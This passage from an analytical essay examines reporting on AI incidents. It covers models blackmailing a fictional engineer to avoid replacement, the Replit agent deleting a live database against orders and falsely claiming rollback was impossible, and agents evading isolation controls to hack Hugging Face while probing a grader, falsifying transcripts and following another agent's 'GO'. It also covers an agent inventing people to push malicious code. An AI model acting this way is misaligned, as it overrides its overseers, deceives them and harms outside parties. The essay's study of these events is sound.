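| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |

The middle column shows the results without an assigned goal, which test the reading that the AI was only following orders. That reading partly holds for GPT-4.1, because nobody told it to use blackmail but it didn't do so without an assigned goal. The reading doesn't hold for Claude Opus 4, because its blackmail rate fell by only ten points when the goal was removed. In this version, the model could even read in the emails that its replacement had exactly the same priorities.

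The results with direct prohibitions are also evidence against reading the model as a system that only does what it is told. In the version with both a goal and a threat, the researchers added rules, one of which forbade using personal affairs as leverage. The rules clearly helped, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs, compared with 96% without the rules.

The same column bears on Hinton's argument. If survival mattered only as a means to a goal people had assigned, a model without such a goal should have accepted replacement. GPT-4.1 did, but Claude Opus 4 did not. Hinton could answer that training had already given the model aims of its own, such as serving the company, and that it doubted its successor would share them. Some models did write that they could not verify the claim about identical priorities. Others wrote "Self-preservation is critical" without first raising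 that doubt, or cited ethical rules that did not exist. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes and doesn't claim to have found a desire to survive.

The threat of replacement can't fully explain this behavior. In a companion test, a supposed competitor asked for confidential blueprints. The researchers assured the model that nobody would shut it down or restrict it, and that leaking the blueprints would gain it no influence. When the models had a goal that conflicted with the firm's, all 16 leaked the blueprints in at least some runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 57% of its runs.

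It is unclear how far the high rates apply outside the test. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make bad behaviour more likely in two Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.6. They implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach and that Kyle's possible successors agreed with him. They also placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a short text, and they concede that models may tend to use whatever information a story gives them. The 96% rate therefore shows that the researchers found a situation in which Claude Opus 4 reliably behaves badly, but it provides very little evidence of how often such situations arise. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, which was before the 2026 incidents that affected outside organisations.

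The last column of the table matters for the same reason. When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, none of them blackmailed anyone, although they all still had the compromising emails. Zero cases in 100 runs rules out a general tendency to blackmail, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The story was also easy to retell because people had designed it that way. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". This doesn't make the measurements less accurate, but it explains why the test involved an affair and a threat instead of something duller, and why many more people remember the letter to Kyle than the control runs.

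### Did stories about hostile AI cause it?

In May 2026, Anthropic offered an explanation of the blackmail. Euronews reported it in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). The Next Web and Ars Technica ran similar headlines: *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), respectively.

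In the underlying research, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues instead say they now think gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. They also considered whether training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, and whether bad lessons had carried over from training on other tasks. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations with a user, in which the model had no tools. That training offered little guidance when the model became an email agent in a tense office plot, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might.

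Fiction comes in at this last step. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. They report several experiments that bear on the idea:

- They gave the AI in a test about sabotaging cancer research different names. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was playing a character to which its safety training applied less. It still behaved badly fairly often under its own name.
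- They trained models on newly written stories about AIs that behave well. These were not about blackmail, but bad behaviour in the tests fell. In the largest such experiment, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.
- They continued with reinforcement learning for good behaviour and found that bad behaviour kept falling, which is hard to explain if the rewards had caused it.

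Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that a scaled-down version of the company's usual training reduced the bad behaviour only slightly before progress stopped. This also suggests that the training did too little, more than that it taught the wrong thing.

This is fairly good evidence that the model's expectations about how AIs behave affect what it does, but much weaker evidence that hostile fiction created those expectations. Testing that directly would require removing such stories from the pre-training text, training a new model and comparing the two, which Kutasov and colleagues did not do. A remedy can also work without reversing the cause of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also brought bad behaviour in the tests close to zero with a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas, and these are not stories about AI. They say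 they are still unsure which features of the stories they used make them effective.

Nonfiction may also have contributed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes claimed to have malicious goals, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that some of these claims seemed to come from published transcripts of AI safety research in the training data. The Next Web and Ars Technica both quote Anthropic blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which covers safety research and worried essays as well as novels.

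The headlines blamed the influence of novelists rather than a gap in Anthropic's safety training, and they presented a "most likely" cause as settled. A reader could conclude that Anthropic had nothing to fix. The articles themselves were more careful. The Next Web said that 96% is not a real-world rate and that the explanation might be incomplete. It also observed that the executive in the story would hardly care whether the threat came from a real wish to survive or from a pattern that imitates one.

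Further training changed the behaviour, though the most obvious method worked badly. Kutasov and colleagues collected about 10,000 examples in which the model declined a similar temptation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues stress that a zero on one test does not rule out other bad behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

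### The Replit agent that "panicked"

The fourth story began outside a laboratory in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from the company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, produced false reports and user data, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

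Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation and posted its replies. In them, the agent wrote that it had made a catastrophic error of judgement and had "panicked". SFist (2025) put the panic before the deletion in its headline, as though the panic had caused it. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had gone "rogue" and tried to cover up what it had done. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported for Fortune that the agent "apologized".

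The same agent's second claim, that the changes could not be rolled back, was easier to check and was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback function that restores an earlier state of a project, including its database. Lemkin apparently believed the agent at first. According to Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about software, Lemkin then tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and recovered the data. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still reported that the changes could not be rolled back, although it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, on the company's backups.

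Journalists had good reason to distrust the agent's account of the incident, but several still repeated what it said about its motive. Masad offered a less dramatic cause. An agent working in the development environment had been able to delete data from the live one, which he said "should never be possible". The missing barrier explains why the command did so much damage, though not why the agent ran it against orders. Replit could fix that without knowing whether the agent had panicked.

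The term "cover-up" also attributes a motive. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, states as fact that the agent fabricated data to hide its error. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. Chatbots also make up data when there is nothing to hide, so establishing a cover-up would require showing that the agent produced the false data after the deletion and in a way that concealed it.

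This was one incident with one customer, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. Lemkin had told the agent not to do what it did, so dismissing the incident as the result of a careless instruction is as mistaken as panicking about it.

### Why a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence

When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model continues a conversation that already contains the instruction, the deletion and the customer's anger. The model might write "I panicked", but so could someone who had only read the same messages, because a person in that position might say it. The statement may still be accurate in some sense, but the model's writing it is weak evidence that it is.

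Researchers can measure how complete such accounts are if they know what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic cites as a reason for caution, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, so in most of these cases the reasoning would not have shown a reader what changed the answer.

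A model's account of its situation also varies from run to run. In its 2025 study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in a test or in real use and asked it to work out which before acting. Over 500 runs of the same blackmail scenario, the model concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It reached no view in the rest. A journalist who saw only one transcript could have quoted it as evidence that the model knew about the test or that it had no idea, depending on the run.

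The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it had called the situation real, and in 6.5% of those in which it had called it a test. What a model writes before it acts can therefore help predict the action, even if it leaves much out. Anthropic cautions that it cannot tell what the model "truly" believed. The link also may not be causal, since whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have led it to blackmail.

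Asking a model to reflect on its situation can change the behaviour one hopes to explain, as the question did here. Without the question, the blackmail rate was at least 86%. With it, the two groups together account for about 80 cases of blackmail in the 500 runs. The 69 undecided runs could add at most 69 more, so the overall rate was between 16% and 30%.

Asking a model directly about its goals is no more reliable. When Anthropic tried to get Claude Opus 4 to state its goals, the finished model usually named harmless ones, such as being a helpful assistant, and occasionally named others that it seemed to have made up on the spot. It also tended to refer to instructions that were not in its prompt. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after extensive training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

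GPT-4's line about making up an excuse is stronger evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. GPT-4 wrote the line before it lied and then did what it had written, while the Replit agent gave its explanation afterwards, to a customer who was demanding one.

### One omission, two opposite mistakes

The retellings repeatedly drop the same few facts. Each omission can make the AI's behaviour look more alarming or more innocent than it was.

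| Fact left out | How the system comes to look more wilful | How the behaviour comes to look like nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote which words | GPT-4 seems to have thought of hiring a worker | GPT-4 seems to have had orders to lie |
| How often it happened | A rare attempt at self-copying becomes what the model does | Blackmail in 86 of 100 runs becomes a freak result |
| The comparison runs | Claude seems inclined to blackmail, though the controls had none | Claude seems to have followed its assigned goal, though it did much the same without one |
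| What people arranged or failed to prevent | The Replit agent alone seems responsible for the damage | The user seems to have given a bad order, though the order was to change nothing |

Which mistake people make probably depends on the picture they start with. Someone who holds the desire view and hears that Claude blackmailed an engineer has no reason to ask about a control condition, because a wish to survive already explains the threat. They would have to learn that no model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Someone who holds the instruction view may hear that the engineer was fictional and ask nothing more, because that seems to explain everything. They would have to learn that Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in more than a third of runs after the researchers had forbidden it.

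Such facts disappear partly for lack of space, but "no assigned goal" takes no more room than "to preserve its own existence". Some facts are also left out because they make poor anecdotes, such as a control run in which nothing happened or a solved CAPTCHA that expired before anyone could use it. People also pass on the version they received. Harari repeated OpenAI's summary almost exactly, and an editor who had checked his essay against the system card would have found no error in it.

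## The agent incidents of 2026 and the dispute over "going rogue"

Harari's readers had no way of knowing what his source left out. The people who argued about AI agents in the summer of 2026 had much more information, because the organisations that ran the tests published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. Even so, people disagreed about whether the agents had followed orders, acted on habits from training or pursued goals of their own.

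Most of the dispute was about agents that were supposed to solve a security exercise and instead acted against real people or companies outside it. This happened at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve secret data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's products have, but OpenAI had set up controls to keep them off the internet and meant them to work separately. The agents got around these controls, exchanged messages on an improvised message board and broke into the servers of Hugging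 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% used the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack.

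The tasks help to explain why. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible because exploiting the weakness named in the task could not achieve what the task required. The agents soon found another way to work out the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. When the news first broke, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the models' main aim seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents expected, so none of this improved their scores.

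Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote an account based on the published reports, says that the instructions limited each agent to the weakness it had been given. Some agents wrote, before they acted, that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead to get a solution, while others declined to take part. These statements are better evidence than the Replit agent's later claim to have panicked.

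Wijk and colleagues examined less than a week of activity and delegated much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The counts are therefore estimates, though these limits do not cast doubt on the main events.

### The AI Security Institute's case

In the same month, the institute ran a different security exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions across 10 of the runs that went beyond the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

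Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but the runs were not independent because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

The permissions were quite different from those at OpenAI. The institute had allowed internet access on purpose, so that agents could download tools, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

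### "Exactly what human beings told them to do"

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told the BBC that "in the Anthropic case" the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. He was almost certainly talking about three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026), in Fortune, quotes his remark and then turns directly to a different case, the institute's. Since that case also involved an Anthropic model, a reader could easily think Seth was talking about it.

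Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt told Claude to break into a machine and retrieve a flag, and stated that everything was a simulation without internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

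| | OpenAI | AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Retrieve a flag through a specified weakness | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | Retrieve a flag from a simulated network |
| Internet access | Blocked by controls that the agents got around | Allowed on purpose | Open by mistake, though the prompt denied it |
| Instructions on real targets | None to attack Hugging Face | None to deceive real people, and none against it | No limit on where to look for the flag |
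| What agents wrote about the situation | Several recognised that the attack was out of scope | Mixed, and still under study | Treated real systems as part of the exercise at first, then diverged |

Seth's remark fits how Anthropic's incidents began. People had asked for an attack and said that nothing was real, and Anthropic found no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own. But the remark doesn't explain what the models did once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all and published it. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

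All three models had been told to capture a flag, so that instruction alone can't explain why only one stopped. The scenarios also differed, which makes this a poor comparison between models. Anthropic has an interest in its conclusion that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It was arranging an outside review with METR, where two of the three Hugging Face investigators work.

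Seth later applied a similar idea to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". In one sense this is true of everything a computer does, so it applies equally to the agents that refused to join the attack. The comparison would be wrong if it meant that a programmer had written the attack into the code. In a post reproduced in Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026), Seth acknowledges that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and writes that evaluations need to improve greatly.

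One agent at OpenAI followed an order from another agent. It had written that its task did not cover Hugging Face and paused. The other agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

The economist Christian Catalini came closer to the habit view. He told Patel's readers that there was no evil intent and that the agents were solving the kind of problem developers had repeatedly trained them on. OpenAI's findings partly support him. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents tried to probe the test environment more often and sent each other more unauthorised messages. Training then reinforced the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the later behaviour more likely.

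OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. People who blame the set-up can fairly cite this result, because it shows that the tendency depends heavily on the conditions in which the model runs. It doesn't show that the original instructions called for the attack.

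### "Without specific prompting"

The institute wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". The phrase means that nobody had asked for the deception, although the agents had been prompted to solve a hacking exercise. This doesn't contradict Seth, who was speaking about a different case.

Headlines can easily drop the word "specific". The law firm Pinsent Masons used *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which could suggest that the agents began hacking without any request. Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, is more dramatic, but the article keeps the qualifier and gives the number of runs and actions.

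The institute also cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent nevertheless seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. If so, saying that it set out to deceive real people overstates its intent, even though real people received the messages. The agent did produce the deception itself, whatever it believed about the developers.

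Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the term from the other side. He was writing in September about later incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian and US government databases. He argues that an agent goes rogue only if it independently decides to do something prohibited, and that OpenAI's agents were not restricted. His evidence for the lack of restrictions is mainly the wording of a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which says only that a review of the agents' internet use is under way. That doesn't establish what the agents were allowed to do.

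By Higgins's definition, "rogue" fits the Hugging Face attack much better than the institute's case. The institute's agents broke no explicit rule about the internet or deception, whereas OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them, and some recognised that they were exceeding their task. The definition fits neither case, however, if "independently decide" requires a kind of agency that no machine has. Higgins believes it does, but then no incident record could count as evidence against his view.

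Failing to forbid an action isn't the same as asking for it, either. An employer who sends someone to look up public data without ruling out burglary hasn't asked for one. Higgins cites the New York Times' report that the agents in the later incidents had been collecting data for mundane tasks and turned to hacking when they struggled.

### Civilizations, sacrifice and excitement

Patel published his account on 29 August, three days after the reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators. He wrote it because the reports, at 38 and 91 pages, were hard to follow. Unlike Harari's version of the GPT-4 test, his account includes most of the facts a reader needs, among them the impossible tasks, the limits on what the agents were meant to do and the missing check. It omits the reduced safeguards and how much less often the model attacked infrastructure under ChatGPT's normal conditions.

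The dispute was mainly about his wording. Patel tells the story as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" and compares two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Some of his phrases stand up better than others:

| Patel's wording | What the reports support | What they do not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI "civilizations" | Agents communicated during three periods, and in the second they divided up work and assigned tasks | A united society, since agents also ignored requests and blocked each other's work |
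| Agents "desperately wanted" to alter their transcripts | Agents put extensive work into altering them | Any feeling of desperation |
| It "probably felt like" a week of failure | Agents made long and unsuccessful attempts at impossible tasks | That the attempts felt like anything |
| Agents made a "sacrifice" | Some gave up their remaining chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer | That they valued what they gave up in the way a person would |
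| A civilization took over "part of OpenAI itself" | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster | Access to the files that make up OpenAI's models |

Patel writes that one agent was "delighted" by the "underground brotherhood" it had created. As evidence he gives a line that begins with the word "Excitement" in square brackets, but that line is a paraphrase by Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had allowed them to publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased others and marked these with curly brackets. Patel kept the brackets without explaining them, so his readers may not know which words are the agent's own. The line in which an agent calls helping its peers altruistic is also a paraphrase. Patel's general impression still has some basis, because other agents did write "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, and "Sacrifice rational".

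"Sacrifice" is the most disputed term. Many of these agents believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One wrote that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero", and giving up a worthless chance is not a sacrifice. In reply, Patel cites a passage in which an agent weighs its large remaining budget against the value of the information to the group, and chooses the group. The passage is good evidence that at least one agent described a real trade-off before making it, but not that the agent feared its end, although another agent used the word "permadeath".

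Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* gives two of his reasons: such language distracts from OpenAI's poor precautions, and it could persuade people that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. Gizmodo also quotes Catalini, who wrote that the agents "did not want to sacrifice themselves". The reports don't establish that either, because they only describe what the agents wrote and did. Flatly denying that the agents wanted anything depends on a theory of what wanting is, just as Patel's language does.

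Critics of human-like wording can get the facts wrong too. Axios introduces the dispute by attributing the hack to all 1,200 agents on the message board, but about 500 of them did not take part. This error is unrelated to the choice of verbs, and it makes the agents look more united than Patel's own figures suggest.

### Whether too little human comparison misleads

The investor and policy adviser Sriram Krishnan and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also objected to Patel's language. The philosopher Henry Shevlin and roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, replied that people can also err by comparing AI with humans too little. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls roon an extremely unofficial representative of OpenAI.

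Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, makes this case in most detail. He argues that someone who thinks of agents as roughly human-like would expect everything they did at OpenAI, such as forming a hierarchy, making sacrifices to help others or refusing to cooperate, while someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new explanation for each behavior. Goedecke relies on Dennett's intentional stance and points out that people already say Amazon "wants" something without thinking the company has feelings. He adds that human-like language need not excuse anyone, since OpenAI would still be responsible if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face.

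The reply about responsibility is logically convincing, but Petersen and Almor's experiment did not settle whether readers actually excuse a company when its AI sounds human. The argument about prediction is weaker than it looks because Goedecke applies it after the event. Comparing agents to humans can explain both agents that join an attack and agents that refuse, so the comparison would have fitted almost any mixture of the two.

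The comparison with people also fails to account for the agents' silence. Patel quotes the investigators' finding that no agent tried to alert a human, including the many that noticed the conduct was unethical. Among 1,200 people, one would expect at least a few to report it, and Patel had expected the same of the agents. Shortly before the reports appeared, he interviewed Greenblatt, one of the investigators, and doubted that AI systems would conspire to pass a test, that others with different tasks would join them, and that none would report it. Greenblatt already knew of evidence against all three doubts but could not mention it. The third doubt rests on a comparison with people, so thinking of the agents as human-like made that prediction worse.

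Dropping the comparison altogether also makes the incident harder to understand. A reader who expects a program to stop once it has the correct answer couldn't explain why the agents went on for days. Their conduct makes sense only given what they had concluded about the scorer, much as the o3 model's conduct depended on what it had learned about its grader. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that it is extremely hard to describe the incident without human-like language. OpenAI itself wrote that one agent "forgot its initial qualms". But words such as "believed" and "tried" are enough to explain the attack, and "giddy" and "brave comrades" add nothing to the prediction.

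The writer Venkatesh Rao takes a position between the two camps, suggesting that the agents' language may have helped produce their behaviour without accurately describing it. This is plausible, since each message became part of what other agents read before they acted. An agent that reads about a "collective" may go on to act as a member of one would, whether or not a collective exists in any deeper sense. Rao's suggestion would also explain why a message saying only "GO" was enough to restart an agent that had already stated a good reason to stop.

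### What the dispute can reveal about ordinary readers

The people in this exchange were mostly researchers, investors, engineers and professional commentators, and some had a stake in the outcome. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that others would use Patel's essay to argue for shutting down open-source AI. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's first disclosure was a public relations exercise first and an admission of fault second. An objection to the word "civilization" may therefore be partly an objection to a policy the word could be used to justify.

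In this exchange, Patel, Catalini and Goedecke accepted much the same sequence of events but disagreed about what drove it. If people who follow AI for a living disagree about this, better reporting of the facts alone probably won't bring other readers to a single explanation.

The replies to Seth's post can't show how common each explanation is among the public. Hurley's copy of the post records 1.3 million views and 266 replies, about one reply for every 5,000 views. People who reply to such a post are unlikely to resemble those who read it and move on, so a poll such as YouGov's on responsibility is a better guide to public opinion. Many people will have seen only a headline about the story. Straight Arrow quotes a CNBC headline in which the models "broke out" of their training environment, and an ABC7 headline in which OpenAI says its technology "acted on its own".

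Both camps also made claims about readers that nobody has tested. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) calls Patel's account compelling because it was understandable, and Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, writes that such accounts are causing fresh waves of anxiety. Both may be right, but the attack is alarming in any wording, so finding out what "civilizations" adds would require comparing readers' reactions to Patel's essay and to a plainly worded version of it. Gizmodo's reporter, who had used "groupthink" and "altruism" in his own coverage of the hack, says he never meant to imply consciousness, but nobody asked his readers how they understood those words.

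## Who is blamed, and which other systems are distrusted

Once readers have settled on a cause for an incident, they usually decide whom to blame, based partly on who seems to have meant harm, and whether to trust other AI systems less. Researchers have tested both judgments in vignette experiments. Most of the vignettes describe a system that did its assigned job badly, so the results may not fully apply to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went beyond their task.

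### Whether a robot can have a guilty mind

In law and everyday morality, someone usually counts as guilty only if they committed a harmful act and had a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that the act would do harm. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) examined whether people judge machines in the same way. The study analysed answers from 513 people in the United States, who each read one of 12 versions of a story. In the story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions", whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether rain diluted it or many people fell ill.

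Participants ascribed knowledge to the robot about as much as to the human and the company, partly because the text had told them whether Jarvis knew. To test whether participants meant this literally, Stuart and Kneer asked them to rate several wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants didn't favour the cautious wordings for the robot, which is evidence against the idea that people speak of a robot's knowledge only figuratively. However, all the wordings appeared on one screen, so a participant in a hurry could have given them the same rating.

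The answers about desire are more informative, because the story never mentioned what Jarvis wanted. Participants were more inclined to agree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater if he knew about the pollution, and this effect was about the same for the robot, the human and the company. But the average answer stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version, so participants mostly didn't attribute this desire to any of the three.

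Blame depended mainly on knowledge. Stuart and Kneer reported a partial eta squared of 0.22 for knowledge and 0.04 for the kind of agent. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains after setting the others aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, the reverse of how people usually judge each other.

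Stuart and Kneer suspect that when somebody is harmed, people look for a human who is really responsible. They asked only about Jarvis, so their data can't show whether the missing blame went to the farming company, the robot's maker or nobody. The evidence for the reversal is also weak, because only about 43 people read each version and just one of the two comparisons reached statistical significance, narrowly (*p* = 0.047, against *p* = 0.078 for the other). Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found the ordinary pattern in two experiments with 944 people in total, who blamed a hospital's AI more if its decision led to a patient's death.

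People sometimes blame machines more than humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

Discrimination is a useful test of how far perceived intent matters, because people judge it largely by motive. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, based their experiments on a hiring algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it marked down women. In one experiment, 770 people in the United States read about either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources specialist that had systematically given female applicants lower ratings, then answered questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

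| Average rating of... | Algorithm | Human specialist | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motive (for example, "dislikes women") | 59 | 75 | 0.58 |
| Intention not to hire women | 54 | 75 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |

People were less outraged by the algorithm but not indifferent, and on average they rated its prejudice above the midpoint of the scale. Bigman and colleagues found the gap in outrage again in several other samples, though it was smaller (*d* = 0.26) among 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. In two of their experiments, the gap became significant only after they recruited more participants. Adding participants in this way makes false positives more likely, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given the number of replications.

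Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI distinguished more between algorithms and humans.

Bigman and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that people are less outraged because they see an algorithm as less motivated by prejudice. The ratings fit this explanation, but they would also fit if anger led people to suspect worse motives. A later experiment provides a better test because it changed the apparent motive directly. Some of its 737 participants read that the algorithm, much like a human on a hiring committee, "develops its own tastes and social preferences", while others read that it was a tool that computes information.

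The first description is close to the desire view, and it raised ratings of prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues calculate that the added motive made people angrier, while something else about the human-like description, which they don't identify, made them less angry by about the same amount. In this experiment, at least, the description changed the motive people saw in the AI without changing their overall outrage. Petersen and Almor and Hou and colleagues could not test for this in their experiments on wording, because they didn't ask participants what the AI wanted.

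The motives of the people behind an algorithm may matter more. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's programmers worked for a company known to be hostile to women, and told others that the company treated women and men equally. Outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale in the first group, almost the same as for a human who discriminated (5.85), and 4.96 in the second. People may have assumed that sexist programmers build sexist algorithms, or they may have disliked everything connected with a sexist company.

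*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) conflicts with the earlier finding that people see less malice in machines than in humans. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects. The conference abstract doesn't describe the stories used, so it is hard to tell why the results differ, but it would be unwise to assume that the earlier finding always holds.

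### Whether blaming the AI protects its maker

Critics worry that an AI system can become a "responsibility shield", taking blame that belongs to the people behind it. Freire and colleagues warned against talk of a self-driving car's poor judgement for this reason. The worry is justified only if blaming the AI leads people to blame its maker less.

Suppose a reader rates the company's blame for an incident at 80 out of 100 and the AI's at 20. After reading that the AI acted on its own initiative, she raises the AI's rating to 60. If she leaves the company's rating at 80, she has added to the total blame. She has moved blame from the company to the AI only if she also lowers the company's rating, in this case to 40 if the total stays the same.

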